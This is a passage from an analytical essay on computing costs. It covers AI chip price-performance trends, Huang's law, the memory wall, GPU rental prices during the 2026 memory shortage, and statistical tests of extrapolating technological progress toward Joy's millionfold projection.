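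| Others | 1.3 to 2.4 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

On this scale, the average was about 0.92 in early 2023, 0.98 in spring 2024 and 2.3 in late 2025. For the first year and a half, buyers spent most of their money on the H100, whose price hardly fell, and the average rose by only 6% a year. Some spending went to the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to meet US export rules, which offered about a third as much computing power per dollar. Then Blackwell chips rose to nearly four-fifths of spending, and the average roughly doubled in a year.

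So the 49% comes mainly from a single change of generation. A line from the first quarter to the last rises by only 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because the series stayed flat and then rose sharply. The same measurement in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth. Twelve quarters are enough to show that AI companies recently got much better value, but too few to judge the pace over decades reliably.

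The prices also measure different things. NVIDIA sells to outside customers, so Epoch AI used what those customers paid, including NVIDIA's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly used their own chips or rented them out, so Epoch AI used what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. This is why the TPU v6e appears to give two and a half times the value of a GB300. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the TPU. The low procurement costs can't explain the growth, though. The average for only the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately is lower in both the first and last quarters but rises slightly faster, by about 46% a year.

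Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its best chips and that large customers negotiate. Year of release explains only about half of the variation in the release prices they collected. Speeds come directly from specifications and follow the trend much more closely, so price is the less reliable part of every ratio in this section.

### Shorter numbers and tensor cores

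In Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 is slightly slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than the H100 of 2022, at 62 trillion operations per second against 67 trillion. The B200 is more than twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, at 2,200 trillion against 990 trillion. NVIDIA used the new chip's extra transistors to speed up AI work.

Arithmetic on short numbers is fast because it needs smaller circuits. In long multiplication, for example, two four-digit numbers require sixteen single-digit products, while two two-digit numbers require four. Across the AI chips in its 2023 analysis, Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores ran about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. On average, arithmetic was about thirteen times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers and eighteen times as fast with 4-bit ones. At the usual doubling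 time of 2.3 years for 32-bit speed, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress.

Designers can make each of these switches only once, and the long trends include them. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the early years of their 16-bit series. They justify this by noting that those chips handled 16-bit work at 32-bit speed. Their 32-bit series has a similar step in 2020, when NVIDIA's tensor cores began to accept the TF32 format. Despite its name, TF32 keeps only 19 bits, so users who need all 32 have seen slower progress than 31.3% a year.

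Zheng and colleagues' two trends give a rough estimate of how much the shorter formats add. The computing power a dollar bought grew by a factor of 1.69 a year at the shortest format and 1.43 a year at 16 bits, so shortening the format contributed a factor of about 1.2 a year. That is a doubling about every four years, roughly what one would expect if designers halved the number of bits that often. The shortest format on the newest chips has four bits, which can be halved only twice before a number is a single 0 or 1, so at the same pace this source of growth would run out in about eight years.

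Epoch AI tried to keep format changes out of its spending-weighted series by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. The correction is incomplete for the newest chips, because the GB300's generation does 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, rather than twice as fast. The GB300 scores a third higher per dollar than the GB200 on Epoch AI's measure, although the two run at the same speed at 16 bits.

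The effect also appears over longer periods. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. Computing power per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, or 49% a year, the same as the spending-weighted rate. At 16 bits, the GB300 is only about 120 times as fast, so the gain per dollar is 22-fold, or 41% a year. Several lines of evidence thus give decent support to an annual growth rate in the low forties for AI work at 16 bits.

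### Huang's law

NVIDIA's supporters cite much higher rates under the name Huang's law, which has no fixed wording. Christopher Mims wrote in a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. According to Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Jensen Huang himself claimed a 25-fold gain every five years, or a doubling every thirteen months. By 2024 Huang was presenting a thousandfold gain in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138% a year.

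All of these versions give a chip's speed but not its price. The 2024 version also compares speeds measured in different ways. It starts with the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second and ends with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity. Sparsity means that the chip skips zeros, which doubles its peak speed, but only for AI models in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The table removes these differences one at a time.

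| Comparison | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| P100 at 16 bits to B200 at 4 bits with sparsity, 2016–2024 | 1,050 | 138% |
| The same chips, both at 16 bits without sparsity | 118 | 82% |
| V100 to B200, both with tensor cores and at 16 bits, 2017–2024 | 18 | 51% |
| The same pair, per dollar | 5 | 26% |

The last row uses Zheng and colleagues' prices, $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100 and $18 for the B200. Its growth rate of 26% a year is much lower than the 43% they fitted to 16-bit speed per dollar, presumably because their data include chips that predate the V100 and have no tensor cores. Moving the starting point by one year is enough to exclude the introduction of tensor cores from the trend. A comparison of two chips is a crude measure, and 26% leaves out gains that AI developers did get, but it is a better guide than 138% to growth after those gains.

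NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down the gains by source. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, reports Dally's account of a thousandfold gain in ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, sparsity 2 and better manufacturing only 2.5. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the account to a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. He raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the one for manufacturing to 3, and added a factor of 2 for larger chips.

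The factor of 12.5 for instructions comes from doing more arithmetic with each one. Before a chip does any arithmetic, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it will work on. By Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, this preparation uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. A tensor-core instruction starts a whole grid of multiplications at once, so the preparation adds only 16% to 22% to the energy used for arithmetic. Removing this remaining overhead entirely would save less than a fifth of the energy, so most of the possible saving has already been made.

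Dally nevertheless expects another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. His forecast is more credible because his team found several of the earlier gains, but he gave no date and works for the company that sells the chips. A tenfold gain would be a little over three doublings, compared with the twenty required for Joy's projection.

### Twenty and thirty years at these rates

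The table extends the main trends over Joy's time span at a constant rate.

| Trend | Growth per year | Gain in 20 years | Gain in 30 years | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 49% | 2,900 | 157,000 | 35 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed | 40.8% | 940 | 29,000 | 40 |
| The same, 32-bit speed | 31.3% | 230 | 3,500 | 51 |
| The same, memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 184 |

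None of these rates produces a millionfold gain in thirty years, and in twenty years even the fastest falls short by a factor of more than 300. Joy's lower guess was that a PC 10,000 times faster might be enough for someone who wants to design diseases. That increase would take 23 years at 49% a year and 34 years at 31.3%.

The uncertainty in the 49% is also much larger than it looks. Computing per dollar rises about 470-fold in twenty years at 36% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and about 25,000-fold at 66%, the top. Joy's 58% lies inside that interval. The interval is wide because the series covers three years. It allows only for scatter around a steady trend, not for a change in the trend.

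### The memory wall

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, both per chip and per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew by 9.0% a year. Bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, grew by 7.8% a year. These figures are based on the price of the whole chip, which a buyer has to pay, so they may understate progress in the memory itself.

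In 2016 NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory, a faster type of memory, in its data-centre GPUs. Bandwidth rose faster in models with it than in models that kept the older type. But the models with the faster memory cost more, so most of the advantage disappeared when Del Sozzo and colleagues divided bandwidth by price.

The first chip in their data, NVIDIA's Tesla C870 of 2007, could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte (eight bits) from memory. The B200 can do about 280 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte. A program that does fewer than that on each byte it reads will leave part of the B200's arithmetic capacity idle, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

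When a language model runs for a single user, memory speed can matter far more than processor speed. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in a B200's 192 gigabytes of memory. To produce each word or piece of a word, the chip must read every parameter once and do about two operations with it. The reading takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8,000 gigabytes a second, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The processor would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling its speed would make almost no difference to the user.

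A company with many customers can avoid most of this waste by reading each parameter once and applying it to hundreds of requests together. In principle, about 280 simultaneous requests would keep the B200 fully busy. Someone running a model at home for one conversation can't do this, though a person running many copies on a problem at once would get the same benefit. Shorter number formats help in both cases, since a 4-bit version of a model is a quarter the size of a 16-bit version and takes a quarter of the time to read. Some other programs barely use memory. A search through encryption keys, for example, can use nearly all the arithmetic a chip offers.

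Programs typically reach 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed when training AI models and 5% to 20% in common supercomputer work, according to figures cited in Epoch AI's 2023 analysis. If arithmetic speed keeps improving faster than memory, those fractions will tend to fall, and useful computing per dollar will grow more slowly than peak speed per dollar.

Chip designers have responded by giving more weight to memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page introduced an index of how well hardware runs AI models, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in these totals may come from buying more chips, but the gap between them suggests that new chips are improving faster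 at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI also found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing 4.1-fold a year. Demand for high-bandwidth memory exceeded supply, and its price jumped in early 2026.

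## Market prices of computing in 2025 and 2026

Better chips make computing cheaper for customers only if sellers pass on the gain. Technical price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its list price or production cost, while a renter's price-performance is its speed divided by the rent. In late 2025 and early 2026, new chips offered much more computing per dollar by the technical measure, but renters of older chips got less per dollar because their rents rose by about 40%.

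### The rent of an unchanged chip

NVIDIA's H100 is convenient to follow because its speed is fixed, so any change in its rent is a change in the price of computing. The table's figures come from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. Prices are in dollars per chip per hour. The contract column gives the range of the middle half of market prices. On-demand means rental without a fixed term.

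| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Spring 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | Sold out | 2.83 |
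| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out | – |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell by 44%, or about 21% a year, so a dollar rented about 26% more computing each year on the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers had spare chips in those years and undercut one another to rent them out. The rent then rose by 38% in five months, back to its level of two years earlier. Most observers had expected it to fall further once NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, arrived in large numbers.

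The owners of those H100s had already paid for them, so most of the extra 65 cents an hour was probably profit.

Rents were still high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price of completed rentals on 16 October, which was 4.6% higher than a month earlier. The figure covers neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. It comes from a different index than the $2.40 figure, so the increase may partly reflect a difference in method. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero."

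### Contract prices and posted prices

SemiAnalysis builds its one-year index from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the result against completed deals. The prices assume that the customer pays about a quarter of the price in advance. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because they attract both ordinary companies and AI laboratories that have used up the capacity in their longer contracts.

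Outsiders can't check the survey answers, and SemiAnalysis sells the fuller data and brokers some of the deals. The published range is also wide. In March 2026 it ran from $2.00 to $2.70, a spread slightly larger than the rise since October. A customer who bargained well in March might have paid no more than some customers did the previous autumn.

A worse defect of posted prices is that a provider usually leaves its on-demand price unchanged for months while the share of its chips in use rises and falls. The on-demand range in the table stayed the same from November 2025 to January 2026, and then no chips were left to rent. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which it calculates hourly, did not reflect the shortage either. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. The index combines market prices with the contract survey, gives the largest cloud companies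 the most weight and excludes implausible jumps.

An individual who wants a thousand chips for one day would pay about $66,000 at the October transaction price, or $85,000 at the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour per chip. But such short rentals depend on the capacity left over from longer contracts, so in a shortage, providers may turn these customers away before raising prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a single Blackwell chip.

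### From AI services to memory chips

Demand for AI services started the squeeze on computing supply. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, according to SemiAnalysis. Agents accounted for much of the new use because they work through many steps and often run in large numbers at once. Image and video generation also added to demand.

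Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. Epoch AI warns that the two are hard to compare directly, but if the estimates are even roughly right, customers must have faced higher prices, queues or limits on use. On the supply side, the largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026.

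AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM, the working memory that phones and PCs also use. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM and have limited factory space, so the shortage spread to other industries. The market research firm IDC (2025) described this as a "zero-sum game", in which each silicon wafer used for an AI chip's memory is one fewer for a phone or a laptop.

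IDC expected supplies of DRAM to grow by 16% in 2026 and supplies of NAND, the memory that stores files, by 17%, both below the historical norm. ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* adds an older cause, which is that manufacturers invested too little after the post-pandemic slump. SemiAnalysis reported that by early 2026 contract prices were heading for about four times their year-earlier level for DRAM in phones and five times for DRAM in PCs and servers.

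Higher memory prices then pushed chip rental prices up further. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators postponed or cancelled new installations, so fewer new chips reached the rental market. Other operators rushed to buy before the next price increase, which made hardware even scarcer.

### Phones, PCs and gaming cards

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, cites IDC's December forecast that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity by late 2026. IDC expected PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. It expected PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. It also expected the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

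The increase in the average phone price overstates how much the price of any particular phone has risen. IDC expected shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no individual phone's price changes.

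Phones under $200 would fall from 42% of the market to 19%. If they cost $130 on average, and average prices above and below $200 stayed constant, this shift alone would raise the overall average price by about 29%, more than half of the 50% increase that IDC's figures imply for the two years. The estimate is rough because some phones leave the cheap group only when their price rises, for example from $190 to $210, and IDC did expect every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%. Even if the average rises only because cheap phones disappear, a buyer with $100 to spend is still worse off if nobody makes a $100 phone.

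Gaming cards are the consumer product closest to Joy's powerful home computer, and the same shortage affects them. Each card has its own DRAM, made by the same three manufacturers. If memory makes up a fifth of a card's cost, a fourfold rise in its price raises the cost of the card by 60%. The maker can charge more, fit less memory or sell fewer cards. Less memory would particularly hurt people who run AI models at home, because a model that doesn't fit in the card's memory runs far more slowly. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the gaming card offered much more arithmetic per dollar than the H100, but that advantage may not hold at 2026 shop prices.

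### How a rise in rent cancels a year of progress

At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, $10,000 bought about 5,900 hours of H100 time. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it bought about 4,300 hours, or 28% fewer.

If chips improve at 40.8% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed per dollar, and profit margins stay the same, a customer who waits a year would get 1.41 times as much computing for the same money. If scarcity also raises all rents by 40% during that year, the customer would get 1.41 ÷ 1.40, or almost the same amount as before. The rent increase would therefore cancel about one year of improvement at the 16-bit rate, or about fifteen months at the slower 32-bit rate of 31.3% a year.

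If rents stay 40% above their old path and chips keep improving at the same rate, the customer stays a year behind but computing power per dollar grows as fast as before, so Joy's millionfold increase would arrive a year late. If rents later fall back to the old path, the customer recovers the lost year. Long-run growth would slow only if rents kept rising relative to that path, and they would have to rise by about 40% a year relative to it to stop progress altogether.

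For the same reason, a price swing distorts a short record more than a long one. If prices rise 40% at the end of a three-year record, underlying growth of 41% a year in computing per dollar is measured as 26%. With a thirty-year record, it is measured as a little over 39%. The H100 series is therefore good evidence of what computing cost in a given month and of how far the market can depart from the engineering trend, but very poor evidence of the trend itself. The fall in prices from 2023 to 2025 was just as misleading in the other direction, since part of it came from the end of an earlier shortage.

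### A passing shortage or a lasting change

Earlier booms suggest that prices will come back down. Memory makers have repeatedly built factories when prices were high, then had to sell the extra output cheaply. Memory prices climbed in 2017 and 2018 and fell steeply in 2019. Gaming cards sold far above their list prices in 2021, when people were buying them to mine cryptocurrencies, until that demand disappeared because the currencies crashed and Ethereum, the main network that used such cards, ended mining. The H100's rental price had nearly halved after its first peak. Ubrani and Reith (2026), analysts at IDC, said in March that the era of bargain PCs was over "for now".

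But IDC has repeatedly pushed back the date when it expects a recovery. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow slightly in 2027, and Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to settle by the middle of that year. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave a much gloomier forecast for 2026. The December forecast was slightly better for shipments in 2026 but far worse for 2027. According to InternetUA's *Смартфони знову подорожчають* (2026), a Ukrainian report on that forecast, IDC expected the average phone price to peak only in the second quarter of 2028.

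| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 | Average phone price, 2026 | Expected relief in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | $523 | Prices settle by mid-2027 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – | $581 | – |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% | $586 | Second half of 2028 |

The firm's expected date for relief in memory prices moved back by about a year in ten months. This counts against its early optimism, but it is also a reason to distrust its confident forecasts of permanent scarcity. In their February forecast, Popal and Jeronimo called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical" while expecting memory prices to settle by mid-2027.

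The better argument for a lasting change is that large buyers get served first. AI laboratories sign rental contracts of four or five years and were also renewing contracts for older H100s, which kept those chips off the market. New memory capacity is likely to go to AI and servers before phones. Size helps among phone makers too. IDC (2026) expected Samsung, which had secured its memory supply, to gain market share while Android shipments as a whole fell by 20%. Large buyers can also bear higher prices. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before businesses cut back. Its evidence for that return is mostly its own experience, but a household buying a laptop has no comparable income to offset the price.

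A collapse in AI spending might not help individuals as quickly as the end of cryptocurrency mining did. Miners used ordinary gaming cards, which they could resell to gamers. Most data-centre chips don't fit a home PC, and their memory is built into the package. Factories could switch back to making consumer memory, but that would take time. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that analysts expected no rebound in PC sales even if the AI boom slowed, and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes only a slight recovery in 2028.

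Futures prices would offer a more direct test, because they would show what traders expect rents to be in 2028. CME Group, a large futures exchange, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents in October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have regulatory approval in time. Such contracts would also behave differently from oil futures. An unused hour of computing is lost, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so nobody can stockpile computing in quiet months and sell it in a shortage.

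On this evidence, a long shortage followed by falling prices is more likely than a permanent end to cheaper computing. High prices give memory makers a strong reason to expand, and nothing in the rental data suggests that chips have stopped improving. Suppliers may well keep serving large buyers first after the shortage ends. Individuals would then get hardware later and at a higher price than the technical trend implies, though they could still buy the output of AI models from the companies that outbid them.

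## Statistical tests of extrapolation

Every projection of cheaper computing, including the expectation that prices will fall again after the shortage of 2026, assumes that a technology that has improved at a steady rate will keep doing so. Computing has only one history, which isn't much of a test, so researchers have pooled the cost records of dozens of technologies and run hindcasts, in which they forecast a past period using only earlier data and compare the forecast with what happened. They found that steady rates of improvement tend to continue, but that errors over twenty years are much larger than one would expect from a trend line on a chart.

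### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for how costs fall. They collected inflation-adjusted unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment, transistors and beer, with records spanning 10 to 39 years.

| Formula | What the cost depends on |
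|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | Time: cost falls by a fixed percentage each year |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles |
| Wright's law, lagged | The same, with a delay of one year |
| Goddard | Annual production, because larger factories are cheaper per unit |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
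| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 after studying the cost of making aircraft. People often explain it as learning by doing, since workers and managers find better methods as they make more of a product.

For each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted the same as a forecast of half the true cost. Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parameters fits random variation in the past data.

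Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, and the difference between them was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% a year, but the error in the cost itself grows much faster. In their forecast for household solar electricity, based on data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected to be wrong by a factor of about two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

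In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out why Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike. If cost falls exponentially over time and cumulative production rises exponentially, cost also follows Wright's law, with an exponent equal to the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the logarithm of transistor prices fell by 0.498 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582. Sahal's formula therefore gives an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.85 found by a direct fit.

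At that exponent, the price of a transistor falls by a little under 45% each time cumulative production doubles, so a millionfold fall requires cumulative production to grow by a factor of about 12 million.

When Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies, the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons. It also had an unfair advantage because the tests used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

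### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, recast the generalised Moore's law as a statistical model that predicts the size of its own errors. The model describes the natural logarithm of cost, *y*, from one year to the next:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. A drift of −0.50 means that cost falls by 39% in a typical year. The random shock in year *t* is v(t). A share θ of each shock repeats the following year, so the noise is correlated. If θ is 0.63, a shock that lowers *y* by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, or how much they typically differ from the drift.

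This process is called a random walk with drift. Its shocks have permanent effects because each year starts where the last one ended.

The forecast itself is simple: take the latest cost and extend it at the average past rate. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because a limited record gives only a rough estimate of the drift. With *m* yearly changes on record and a horizon of τ years, and without correlated noise, the variance of the error (its expected square) is

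K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the misjudged drift. For a twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate. With 40 yearly changes the second term falls to 10. Correlated noise makes the formula longer:

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

At θ = 0.63 this nearly doubles the variance over long horizons, which widens the range of likely outcomes by almost 40%.

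### The hindcasts

Of 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated drift and volatility from only six years of data at a time, so that even short records would yield many tests. This produced 6,391 forecasts of already recorded costs, up to twenty years ahead. They then ran the same tests on many simulated sets of technologies, with records of the same lengths, to find out how large the errors should be if the model were right.

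Without correlated noise, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Estimating θ from the individual records gave about 0.25, which was still too low. A value of 0.63 matched the errors at all twenty horizons, within the scatter expected from the simulations. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched, so the agreement is partly built in, but there was no guarantee that one value would fit all twenty horizons.

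A better argument for extrapolation is that forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from four yearly changes to sixteen, roughly as they should if rates of improvement were stable. If the rates had changed often, old data would have been misleading and short records would have given the best forecasts.

There is much less evidence over the horizons that matter for Joy's projection. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one forecast twenty years ahead. Based on the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, those nine allow 121 such forecasts, 54 of them for the cost of American milk. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally did not change their overall results much. They also found signs of bias beyond eleven years, with progress tending to be slightly slower than the model had predicted.

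### Twenty years of transistors

Farmer and Lafond's transistor record covers 38 years, giving 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over twenty years the natural logarithm of cost should fall by 20 × 0.50 = 10, so a dollar would buy about 22,000 times as many transistors.

The forecast error depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8. Correlated noise raises this to 56.9. The standard error is the square root of 56.9, about 7.5, times the volatility, or 1.81. The 95% range for the gain extends 1.96 standard errors, or a factor of about 35, either side of the central forecast, from 630-fold to 770,000-fold. A millionfold gain needs a fall of 13.8 in the logarithm of cost, which is 2.1 standard errors beyond the central forecast and has a probability of 1.8% under the model.

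The table repeats the calculation for two other computer components and for graphics processors. The last row uses the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed per dollar. They did not estimate a volatility, so the value in that row is calculated from Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile (K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement). Each forecast starts where its data record ends.

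| Record | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes | Central gain in 20 years | 95% range | Chance of a millionfold in 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 22,000 | 630 to 770,000 | 1.8% | 69% |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 8,100 | 29 to 2.3 million | 4.7% | 47% |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 110,000 | 470 to 25 million | 21% | 83% |
| Graphics processors | −0.34 | 0.28 | 18 | 940 | 8 to 120,000 | 0.2% | 15% |

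Based on the older component records, Joy's projection of a millionfold rise had about a 50 percent chance or better of coming true within thirty years, but was unlikely to come true within twenty. The published sources behind those records date from 2009 or earlier, so they mostly cover the decades of rapid improvement. The drift for transistors is also steeper than Flamm's estimate for manufacturing costs. Some of the records in the database are prices, which can fall faster than costs.

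At the recent rate of improvement in graphics processors, the central forecast for thirty years is well below a millionfold gain. A millionfold gain still has a 15% chance because the forecast range is very wide, with a lower end below fortyfold.

### The straight line on a log chart

Forecasters more often plot the logarithm of cost against time, fit a straight line and extend it. The central forecast may be much the same, but this method assumes that each year's departure from the line is temporary. A cost above the line this year does not affect next year's, which should be back near the line.

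Suppose the transistor prices scattered around such a line with a standard deviation of 0.24. The usual regression formula would put the twenty-year gain between about 13,000-fold and 38,000-fold, a far narrower range than 630 to 770,000. A millionfold gain would be almost fourteen standard errors from the regression's central forecast, making it practically impossible under that model. If prices actually follow a random walk, they would scatter more widely around the line, but the regression's range would still widen much too slowly as the forecast reached further ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

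The random walk also has a weakness, because it treats the latest price change as permanent. A random-walk forecast made during the surge in DRAM prices of early 2026 would start from the higher price and include no reversal of the increase, whereas a straight-line forecast would show the increase disappearing. If the shortage passes, as earlier ones did, the straight line will have been more accurate for that episode.

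### Technologies that succeeded

Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records they could find, which probably underrepresent failed products because people rarely keep or publish long cost records for them. Of the 53 technologies they tested, 39 are chemicals and four are electronic hardware. Lafond and colleagues, who used a very similar sample, conceded that it probably has "a strong sample bias". *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) puts the vast majority of technologies in a group whose inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant. This group includes coal, oil and gas, while the cost of nuclear power has risen.

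The objection is weaker for computing than for a new invention. By 2000, computing had been getting cheaper for more than half a century, so the right comparison is with other technologies that had a long record of improvement.

Farmer and Lafond selected their technologies using each full record, including the years their hindcasts were meant to predict. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then rose in price could fail the selection test, although a forecaster at its low point would have expected further progress. The hindcasts therefore probably make extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern of errors when they repeated the analysis on random halves of their sample, but this can't correct for technologies that were never in it. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner,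 Way and colleagues, lists biased data selection, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions among the common faults of technology forecasting.

### A walk with no floor

The random walk model sets no limit on how far costs can fall, even though atoms have a fixed size and chips need energy. Farmer and Lafond reply that some of their 53 records contain abrupt changes of trend, and that the test results already include the resulting errors. These changes were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

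Way and colleagues add evidence that guessing a limit can make forecasts worse than assuming none. Many models of the energy system set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. They also examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Model-based forecasts have done better than expert judgement in other comparisons too. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites Meng and colleagues (2021), who found that experience curves (another name for Wright's law) had predicted energy costs better than experts had.

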